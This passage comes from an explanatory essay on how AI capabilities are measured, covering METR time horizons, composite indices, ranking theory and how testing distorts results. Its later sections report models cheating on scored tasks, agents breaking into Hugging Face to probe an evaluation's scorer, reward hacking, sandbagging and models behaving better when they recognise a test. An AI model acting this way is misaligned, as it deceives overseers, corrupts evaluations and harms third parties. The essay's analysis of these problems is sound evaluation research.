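Here *t* is the length of the task, and σ again turns any number into a probability. METR estimates *h* and β separately for each model. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and σ gives 0.5, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. The slope β reflects how fast the model's chances fall as tasks get longer. With logarithms to base 2, the input to σ changes by β each time the task length doubles.

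Finally, the researchers plotted the horizons against the models' release dates. GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 (April 2025) had a horizon of 110 minutes. Over the whole period, the horizon doubled about every 207 days.

METR's running record of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains in its questions and answers that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long a model can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The 50% success rate describes tasks of about that length as a group, and a model's chance of success on any one of them can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

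The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The latest AI scaling graph*, praises the care in METR's technical report but considers its premise flawed, because METR measures difficulty by human time, and a task that takes people a long time may be easy for a machine, or the reverse. METR's measure has some support. In the original suite, the logarithm of human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success across tasks. But Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that tasks that take people equally long can vary widely in difficulty for models.

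Hours are a ratio scale, so three hours is 5,400 times two seconds. Lee uses those lengths, for GPT-5 and GPT-2, to say that GPT-5 could do tasks 5,400 times "harder". The quotation marks are needed because a task that takes 5,400 times as long is not necessarily 5,400 times as difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and rises close to steadily elsewhere. Getting from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and cover the same distance on METR's chart. Lee's figures put GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes and o1's at 40, so most of that tenfold rise fell in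 the range where difficulty hardly increases.

### From 50% to 99%

On METR's original suite, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. Two points determine a logistic curve, so anyone can calculate the horizons at other success rates, though METR does not publish them.

At 80% success, the odds are 4 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 4 is 1.386. Going from 289 minutes to 27 takes log₂(289/27) ≈ 3.42 halvings. The slope is therefore 1.386/3.42 ≈ 0.405 per doubling, so each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. At 99% success, the odds are 99 to 1, with a logarithm of 4.595, so the 99% horizon is 4.595/0.405 ≈ 11.3 halvings below 289 minutes, or about seven seconds.

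| Success rate | Horizon on the same curve |
|---|---|
| 50% | 289 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | 6.7 minutes |
| 95% | 1.9 minutes |
| 99% | 7 seconds |

The table implies that Opus 4.5 was 99% reliable only on tasks about as short as spotting the shell script, which is hard to believe of a model that could often finish several hours' worth of programming. The seven seconds come from the shape of the curve. METR fits one slope to tasks that range from seconds to many hours, and the logistic formula then sets the curve's values at the ends, regardless of how the model performs there. Kwa and colleagues found a jump in success rates between the tasks under a minute and the longer ones, which a smooth curve cannot capture.

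The 99% horizon is also very sensitive to the slope. For the models in the original paper, the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while for Opus 4.5 it was nearly 11 times shorter. With a ratio of five and the same 289 minutes, the 99% horizon would be about 84 seconds instead of seven. The seven-second figure therefore doesn't prove that the model was useless, and a horizon far beyond the longest task in the suite calls for the same caution.

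METR gives practical reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, no model could reach 99%. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two trends are alike, but this is a guess, since it has not measured horizons at high reliability.

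Many users care most about high success rates. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* argues that a 50% success rate is transformative when a person checks the output and keeps only the good results, but a disaster when the output goes straight to a customer. It estimates that unsupervised commercial use requires a success rate somewhere between 95% and 99.9%.

### How firm the horizons are

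METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, a thirteenfold range. In a post that Lee quotes, David Rein of METR stressed that the group meant it when it called the measurement "extremely noisy".

To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite. The longest take people about 30 hours, but few were close to that length. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks used to estimate the original horizons took people eight hours or less. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate for Opus 4.6, then 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20. That March, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting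 method, and its estimates for recent models fell by up to 20%. In May, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

Longer tasks are an obvious remedy, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000. Lee also doubts that many experienced programmers would give up several weeks for it.

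Scoring decisions can matter even more than the shortage of tasks. In June 2026 METR published three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. They differ in how METR scored attempts in which the model had cheated. Counting those attempts as successes rather than failures raises the horizon. The two larger values also lie far beyond the longest tasks in the suite, so they depend heavily on the fitted curve. METR did not consider the figures robust.

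The human times are uncertain as well, though METR's method treats them as exact. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with that uncertainty included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analyst is pseudonymous and says AI wrote practically all the code, so the exact figures need checking.

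The trend is more reliable than any single horizon. If the suite happens to contain tasks that suit AI, every model's horizon will be too long, but if they are all too long by the same factor, the doubling time doesn't change. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

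Even a well-estimated doubling time depends on the period it covers. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January 2026, it calculated a doubling time of 196 days for the full series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The original estimate was 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240, and the two shorter values fall well below that range. The interval accounted for the choice of tasks and random variation between runs, but it could not account for a possible speed-up in progress, which Kwa and colleagues had discussed separately.

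A forecast depends heavily on which doubling time one picks. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon in February 2026 would have to double 3.8 times to reach 167 hours, roughly a working month. That would take about 11 months at the fastest rate, 16 months at the middle one and two years at the slowest. These estimates don't account for the thirteenfold uncertainty in the starting point.

### Tidy tasks and real work

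Even if METR knew every time horizon to the minute, it would still be measuring performance on self-contained tasks with clear instructions and automatic marking. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that these tasks are so unrealistic that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers. He cites METR's own list of how the tasks differ from real work. None of them involve interacting with other autonomous agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few punish mistakes. Automatic marking also favours tasks that need little judgement.

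Witkin also argues that the people METR timed were a small and biased sample. METR's data show how much this choice matters. On a small set of problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. The models' results fitted the contractors' times but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict. METR therefore advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or a freelancer two hours, though someone who knows the project might finish it in ten minutes.

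METR's main defence is that messiness shortens models' time horizons but doesn't slow their growth. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as novelty or a changing environment. Models did worse on the messier half of the tasks but improved at a similar rate on both halves. METR later found similar exponential growth in other fields, though the length of the horizons varied widely between them. If tidy tasks made every horizon ten times too long, correcting the error would delay any forecast by 3.3 doublings, or less than two years even at 207 days per doubling.

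This is a reasonable answer to people who think the growth is an illusion. It is weaker for work that can't be scored automatically, because a computer could score even the messier half of METR's tasks. METR accepts that progress may be slower on the work needed to automate software engineering. It also found that performance dropped substantially when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

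METR has since tried to include such work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published the group's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities continued to grow exponentially. But when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, the benchmark critic, welcomed the more creative tests and said much more work was needed.

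AI companies have begun to publish results from their own work, which provide another check. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve its models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

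Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* puts the 80% horizon for real tasks at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Estimates on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer. The gap is probably real, but its size is doubtful because the estimates on METR's scale are extrapolated from a composite index and some of the gap may be a difference in units. If OpenAI's times reflect the speed of its own researchers, the 5-to-18-fold difference in speed between insiders and contractors would account for much of the gap, leaving a factor of roughly two to seven.

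Naam also argues that the gap is growing, which would undermine METR's defence of the trend. Judging by OpenAI's figures, whether it is growing seems to depend on the success rate chosen. In March, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks and 13% of the four-to-eight-hour ones. Applying METR's formula to the middle of each range gives a 50% horizon of about 51 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16. These are rough estimates from two ranges of task length, and the 80% values lie far below both ranges, so they carry the same risk as the seven-second figure for Opus 4.5. But Naam, who used more of OpenAI's data, also found slow growth at 80%. METR's 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates on its own tasks, but that may not be true of OpenAI's tasks.

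## What is lost when many scores become one

A model can be better than its rivals at coding and worse at biology. To decide which model is best overall, people have to put these different abilities on one scale, a process sociologists call commensuration. Prices let a town council compare a playground with a road repair in the same way.

With a single score, people can rank models, follow a trend over years and set one cut-off, but they lose the pattern of the separate scores. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about machine learning, gives the example of Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Its four category scores are 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general tests, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. A model that scored 26 in every category would have the same overall score.

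### How weights pick the winner

Anyone who combines scores has to decide how much each one counts. Suppose model A scores 90 on one test and 50 on another, while model B scores 60 and 75.

| Weight of first test | Weight of second test | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 70 | 67.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 66 | 69 |

The models are the same in both rows. A leads whenever the first test has more than 5/11 (about 45%) of the weight, and B leads whenever it has less, so the ranking reflects the weights as much as the models. Equal weights are not neutral either, because their effect depends on which tests are in the average. Adding a third test much like the first, with all three weighted equally, increases A's lead from 2.5 points to nearly 12.

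Changing the weights can't reverse every ranking. A model with scores of 95 and 80 would beat both A and B under any weights. But the leading AI models often have different strengths. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tied at 53 on the Artificial Analysis index. Artificial Analysis found Astra ahead on business workflows and on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work. Fable was ahead on long office projects and scientific programming. A company that wants an agent to run its servers could reasonably choose Astra, while a consultancy that wants reports written could reasonably choose Fable. The index also leaves out cost, which averaged $3.26 a task for Astra and $7.63 for Fable.

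### An average whose contents change

Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the index, from November 2026, which combines nine evaluations. The company tests every model under the same conditions, puts each result on a scale from 0 to 100 and adds up the weighted results. FrontierCode 2.0 counts for 15% of the total, so a model that gains ten points on it gains 1.5 points on the index.

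Putting a result on that scale can involve another choice. AA-Briefcase, the test of long office projects, also counts for 15%. It produces an Elo rating, as in chess, based partly on AI judges' comparisons of two models' work. The company subtracts 500 from the rating and divides by 2,000, so a rating of 1,500 becomes 50%. A lead of 100 Elo points is worth 5 points on the test and 0.75 points on the index. If the company divided by 1,000 instead, the same lead would be worth 1.5 points on the index, although the test's official weight would still be 15%.

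The official weights changed several times in 2026:

| Version | Agents (later "Knowledge Work") | Coding | Science | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 (January) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 4.1 (June) | 34% | 24% | 24% | 18% |
| 4.2 and 4.3 (September) | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| 5.0 (October) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

By October the categories had equal weights again, but the company had dropped or replaced most of the tests inside them. It had good reasons, because tests saturate and it wanted the index to be closer to real work. But scores from different versions are not comparable. VentureBeat reported that the top scores fell from 73 to 50 or below when version 4.0 came out.

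Claude Opus 5 scored 63 on version 4.1.1, which Artificial Analysis (2026) announced in August, and 51 on version 4.3 a month later. Astra scored 53 on version 4.3, two points ahead of Opus, but would seem ten points behind if compared with Opus's earlier score. People can't convert old scores by subtracting a fixed amount, because the drop varies by model. Claude Fable 5 fell ten points, from 60 on version 4.1 when Artificial Analysis introduced that version in June to 50 on version 4.3, while Opus fell twelve.

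Even repairs to the tests can change a model's score enough to matter. For version 4.1.1, the company changed the AI models that grade three of the tests and updated a fourth test. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, more than the gap between first and third place on version 4.3.

### One ability number for every model

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids some of these problems by using a statistical model instead of a weighted average. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which Epoch developed with funding from Google DeepMind. Each AI model gets one number, its capability *C*. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty *D* and a slope α. A computer then searches for the values that best fit all the known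 scores, using this equation:

expected score = σ(α[*C* − *D*])

In Epoch's equation, as in METR's for time horizons, a model should score 50% when its capability equals the test's difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on how long the work takes humans, while Epoch estimates it from the models' scores.

The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models connect them. Suppose an old and a new benchmark both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 88% on the old benchmark and 50% on the new one. Under the equation, the new benchmark is about 20 points harder. If a second model scores 50% on the old benchmark and a third scores 50% on the new one, the third is about 20 points more capable than the second. The real index does this with all its models and benchmarks at once.

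The slope reflects how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to raise its expected score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), and about 35 more to do the same on WeirdML (slope 0.08).

Scores on Epoch AI's index have no natural unit. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, and reports other models' scores with 90% intervals. Epoch AI's *FAQ* compares the index to an IQ test and warns that a score means nothing by itself. Epoch regards a ten-point gain as equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that depends on the equation behind the index, and a different equation could space the models differently.

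The ECI handles saturation well because a harder benchmark extends the scale instead of starting a new one, though old values can shift slightly when Epoch adds data. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, which would be much harder with an index whose contents keep changing. Epoch doesn't set the weights by hand, but it influences the result by choosing the benchmarks. If it added ten more mathematics tests, models that are unusually good at mathematics would tend to rise.

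The method's main assumption is that one number can represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues say this is false and that they chose it for simplicity. The equation still accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. The capability number also predicted METR's time horizons fairly well. It accounted for 85% of the variation in their logarithms, while the median for the 18 single benchmarks with enough data was 62%. This is consistent with Desai and colleagues' finding that capability benchmarks rank models similarly.

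Some of this agreement probably comes from comparing old models with new ones, since GPT-5 beats GPT-4 at almost everything. A single number is less informative about the leading models at any one time. The ten best models in Ho and colleagues' data were within about 0.2 units of one another on the paper's original scale, which is equivalent to four to five months of progress at the usual rate. Among models that close, specialisation can matter more than overall ability. Several Claude models did better than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

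Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for some fields. Its *Domain-specific ECI* gives the example of a model that scores 160 for mathematics and 155 overall, which means it does better on mathematics than on other benchmarks. Such differences can be important for safety, because a model that was exceptionally good at hacking and average at everything else could have an unremarkable general ECI. The general index includes almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 of them to calculate a cyber index.

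Researchers can check how much a conclusion depends on the choice of index by trying another. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers represent AI capability, used the ECI for its main analysis and then substituted the Artificial Analysis index. The results for its first two hypotheses were in the same direction, though the check could cover only 55% of the 18,574 papers.

### Why varied tests make an unstable ranking

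A broader set of tests would make the total depend less on any one of them, but in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (2024), Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt argue that greater diversity also makes a benchmark less stable. They treat a benchmark as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates.

Suppose a benchmark has five tasks and orders models by their average rank. A beats B on three tasks and loses to B on two, so A leads with an average rank of 1.4 to B's 1.6. Then somebody adds a third model, C, which comes last on the first three tasks and between B and A on the other two. A's average rank worsens to 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B now leads, even though neither A nor B has changed and C is worse than B on every task.

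The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that rules for combining rankings can't avoid this sort of problem without giving up something else. With three or more candidates, no rule can do all of the following:

- produce an overall ranking from any set of votes
- put one candidate above another whenever every voter does
- order any two candidates using only how the voters rank those two
- avoid letting one voter decide everything

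Arrow's theorem has limited relevance to benchmarks. It applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, but real tasks may rank models similarly enough that reversals are rare. It also covers only benchmarks that combine rankings. In an average of scores with fixed weights, such as the Artificial Analysis index, adding a model can't change the order of the others.

Zhang and Hardt tested 18 existing benchmarks, seven that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. They measured how much the tasks in each benchmark disagreed about the models, and how much the overall ranking moved after changes that should not matter. Benchmarks with more disagreement were more sensitive to such changes. They observed this pattern in these benchmarks and did not prove it in general, but there is a simple reason to expect it. If every task puts the models in the same order, changing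 the tasks' weights cannot alter that order, but the extra tasks add nothing to the ranking. If the tasks disagree, each one adds information, and the overall ranking depends more on how they are combined.

Safety tests agree with one another less than capability tests do, so a single safety score probably depends more on its maker's choices than a single capability score does.

### Several measures, one decision

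Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco (2026), in *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, object to single scores in AI oversight. Safety, robustness and fairness need not improve together, so a model can get worse on one while its total score rises. They think a single score hides these trade-offs and makes people overconfident, though they understand why regulators want clear thresholds and buyers want comparable ratings.

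A safety grade from the research group EuroSafeAI shows how an average can hide a low score. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* lists DeepSeek V4 Pro with scores of 49, 93 and 68, which average 70 and earn it a B, or "Good". Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent has scores of 50, 68 and 63 and gets a C. If EuroSafeAI graded models by their worst score instead, Grok would keep its C and DeepSeek would drop to a D, or "Poor".

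The Safety Index that Artificial Analysis announced on 1 December 2026 is meant to reflect how well models balance refusing harmful requests with answering harmless ones. To put both on one scale, someone has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one dangerous answer. A hospital and a children's homework service would probably decide differently.

Gasser and colleagues propose "metrics pluralism", a set of separate measures that constrain one another. For an automated hiring system, three measures could cover how well it identifies suitable candidates, whether it selects people from different groups at equal rates, and whether it still works on applicants from other places or periods. A loss of fairness would then be visible even if accuracy improved. They also praise a report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology for dividing the monitoring of AI systems into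 six categories, such as security and effects on users, without combining them into one score.

Many decisions, however, are yes or no. An employer either buys the hiring system or doesn't, and if its accuracy is excellent but its fairness is poor, somebody has to decide which matters more. Gasser and colleagues partly accept this, since they want several measures to discipline judgement, not replace it. In another example, they propose that engineers, independent researchers and affected users regularly review the harm done by a platform that promotes whatever keeps users engaged. But this panel would also have to weigh one thing against another, and unless it explained how, outsiders could not tell whether fairness had influenced the decision.

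Critics can challenge a weight when it is written down. In its index, Artificial Analysis gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on a test of factual knowledge and 5% to avoiding hallucination, or made-up answers. If a new version of a model gains four points in accuracy and its hallucination rate rises by six, its index score goes up by 0.1. A hospital might consider that a terrible trade-off. The company publishes the separate results, so the hospital can recalculate the total with its own weights.

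Published weights are more useful when the separate scores are published too. *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* described a plan to let people who disagreed with Epoch's choice of benchmarks select their own. Artificial Analysis' *Capability Indexes Methodology* describes separate indices for fields such as law, healthcare and finance, each with its own weights. With either approach, users don't all have to accept the same view of what matters.

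Even if the weights are published, a high enough score on one test can make up for almost any failure on another when the scores are averaged. A buyer who thinks some failures are unacceptable can set a minimum for each measure. With a minimum of 55 on both tests in the earlier example, model A fails because of its 50 and model B passes, whatever the weights. But somebody has to choose the minimum, and if it were 45, both models would pass and the buyer would still have to decide between them.

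## How testing changes the systems being tested

A minimum score gives developers a target, which they can sometimes reach without making the model any better. The economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. He warned that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse" when people put pressure on it in order to control something. The better-known version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Goodhart's original wording describes only a tendency, so it doesn't support critics' claim that every AI benchmark must eventually fail.

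Suppose a model can do 60% of some kind of task but scores 75% on a test of it. Some of the test's questions and answers may have been in its training data. Its developer may have tested many versions and published only the best result. Training may have rewarded the model for passing an automatic check, which a model can sometimes do without doing the task. Or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently than it does in ordinary use. People often call all of these "gaming", but the remedies differ. New questions would solve the problem of leaked answers, for example, but they wouldn't stop a developer from publishing only its luckiest result.

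### Leaked questions

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can happen without anyone cheating, because developers train on enormous amounts of text from the web, which also contains benchmarks. As Gasser and colleagues note, OpenAI disclosed in its GPT-4 technical report that several standard benchmarks had accidentally got into the training data.

If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and can solve a share *p* of the rest, its score is *c* + (1 − *c*)*p*. A model that can solve 60% of the questions it hasn't memorised would score 75% if it had memorised 37.5% of the test. Outsiders rarely know *c*, and the developer may not either.

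SWE-bench Verified, the coding benchmark that OpenAI stopped using in February 2026, was especially exposed to leaks because its problems came from 12 public software projects. Anyone collecting text from the web could pick up the original fixes. To look for leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. Another model graded how much each one revealed, and people checked the examples that OpenAI published.

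For some problems, all three models could reproduce the human programmer's fix or exact details of the problem's text. Gemini did so when given only a problem's identifier. Claude quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

Exposure to the problems in training also seems to have raised scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one case, the hidden tests required a parameter that the problem description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the correct version of the software that had introduced it. A competent model that hadn't seen the problem would probably have failed this unfair test, so the leaked problems partly offset the effect of the unfair tests on scores.

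OpenAI's audit gave examples of memorised problems but did not count them, so nobody can use it to correct old scores. The audit found fewer and milder leaks in SWE-Bench Pro, the recommended replacement, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation because so many of the benchmark's tasks were broken.

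### Publishing the best result

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, anyone can ask two anonymous models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a score for each model, much like a chess rating. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that some companies tested many versions of a model in private and then published the score of only the version they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 release in 2025. Google tested ten between January and March of that year, and academic laboratories tested none.

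This inflates scores because every measured score includes some luck. If a company submits several identical copies of a model, their scores will differ by chance, and the highest will usually be too high. If the standard error of each score is 10 points, roughly what the margins in the researchers' experiment imply, the best of two copies will be about 6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 27 about 20.

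In that experiment, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

The Arena's operator, LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, so the gap between their scores is no more than ordinary noise. That's true, but a company that publishes the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

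LMArena has a better case about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues give inconsistent results from their simulation. One passage reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions, and another reports about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena says the researchers simply chose how widely the simulated scores would vary, which determines the size of the gain. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. On an ordinary Elo scale, 11 points would raise a 50% chance of winning to 51.6%.

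The gain plausibly shrinks where it comes from luck, since four times as many votes halve the standard error. New votes wouldn't remove a gain that came from choosing the version whose style Arena voters like best. LMArena considers that a real improvement, and says a good benchmark should help people find the best model. The chosen version does please Arena voters more, but its developer may have rejected a version that was better at everything else.

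The operator also said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, provided the Arena had the capacity. It promised to label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than ten versions at once, and to keep the label until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. The programmer Simon Willison was disappointed with the Arena's first public response because it ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide all but the best one. He added that the hidden scores would have helped people judge how good the companies were at building useful models.

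Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit each company to perhaps three private versions at a time. Several of them work at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and the paper discloses this conflict of interest. The conflict doesn't affect the arithmetic, which applies to any benchmark a company can run in private. Most of those benchmarks have no operator to mark a score as provisional.

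### Training for the score

Developers improve many models by reinforcement learning. A program or another model scores the model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, including mistakes the scorer misses. In SWE-Bench Pro, for example, some tests pass incomplete fixes. OpenAI's AI agents found this fault in 4.1% of the tasks, and its human reviewers found it in 9.4%. A model trained on tasks like those could learn to submit incomplete fixes, which would raise its score without improving its work.

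Training on material that resembles a test can have a similar effect. Singh and colleagues trained versions of one model on different mixtures of data and tested them on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions in the style of the Arena. The model won 23.5% of its comparisons when trained without Arena data and 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the mixture, but it improved little on other tasks. The researchers estimate that Google and OpenAI have each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 models with publicly available weights have together received 29.7%.

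LMArena objects that an AI judge scores ArenaHard, so the result doesn't show that human voters would prefer the trained model. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and the Arena. But that correlation comes from models in general, and they had trained this model to do well on Arena-style questions. Goodhart expected this kind of regularity to break down under pressure, so LMArena's objection is fair.

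Gasser and colleagues think AI is unusually prone to this problem. When a school teaches to the test, someone has to study the test and change the lessons. In AI, they argue, benchmarks feed directly into the reward, and models adapt while people are evaluating them. This overstates how directly testing changes models. A test doesn't normally change a finished model's parameters, so a score has to influence the model through later training, which the developer controls. A developer can keep some tests out of training but may still choose its next training method because of their results.

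In the clearest recent case of AI agents pursuing a score, OpenAI agents in a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had joined the attack. It judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

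METR inferred that motive from records of the agents' actions and writing, and it can't show that rewards in training caused the attack. Agents merely following instructions to do well might also have looked for the scorer. Whatever the cause, a score from such an evaluation would be a poor measure of the skill being tested. METR faced a milder version of the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, whose time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted attempts that involved cheating.

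### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, matters most for tests of behaviour. A model that recognises an arithmetic test still has to do the arithmetic, but one that recognises a safety test can look safer than it is by refusing a harmful request that it would otherwise have carried out. It might also do badly on purpose on a test of dangerous capabilities, as researchers have prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do, and so look less capable than it is.

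In an experimental OpenAI training run in 2025, the rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%. Such awareness could make tests understate misbehaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves in a share *m* of ordinary cases, recognises a share *r* of test cases, and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. The measured misbehaviour rate is then (1 − *r*)*m*. If *r* is 20.6%, a measured rate of 4% corresponds to about 5% in ordinary use, which is a tolerable error for many purposes. If *r* is 90%, the same measured rate corresponds to 40%.

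The real value of *r* is hard to measure. Researchers can look for references to testing in a model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. It may also mention a test but behave as it would have anyway, in which case the calculation exaggerates the error.

Gasser and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen scandal. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency learned that Volkswagen's engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. An AI developer could deliberately build a model that does something similar. Gasser and colleagues add that a model could also learn to do this without anyone directing it.

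To a regulator, Volkswagen's emissions cheating and an AI model that behaves well only in tests look alike, because in both cases the test results are better than performance in actual use. The incentives differ, because Volkswagen's engineers knew they were cheating, while the model's developer may be as misled as the regulator. A misled developer has a reason to help look for the problem, at least if finding it wouldn't delay a product.

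Measuring performance in ordinary use is one check that would work in both cases. AI companies and governments do far less of this than pre-release testing. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that monitoring after release was still underdeveloped and lacked even a common terminology.

### Running out of hard questions

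A benchmark can also stop being useful even when nobody has gamed it. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on its 50 problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had found errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and revised the set, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

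Tier 4 may well have measured real progress until scores reached the top of its scale. Each of its 43 problems is worth 2.3 percentage points. Two models near the top can differ by only a problem or two, which could easily be due to chance.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, treat saturation as a kind of depreciation. They use "validity" in a narrower sense than construct validity, for how well a benchmark separates the best models, and write it like this:

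*B* = Σ ω φ(θ − *c*)(1 − *z*)

The sum runs over all the questions. Each question has weight ω and difficulty θ, and *c* is the ability of the best current models. The function φ is highest when θ equals *c*, because a question that all the leading models can answer, or that they all fail, doesn't distinguish between them. The last term, *z*, ranges from 0 to 1 and reflects how far the question has leaked or developers have trained for it. In this model, the random error in a score is proportional to 1/*B*, so a benchmark that loses half its validity produces scores with twice the random error.

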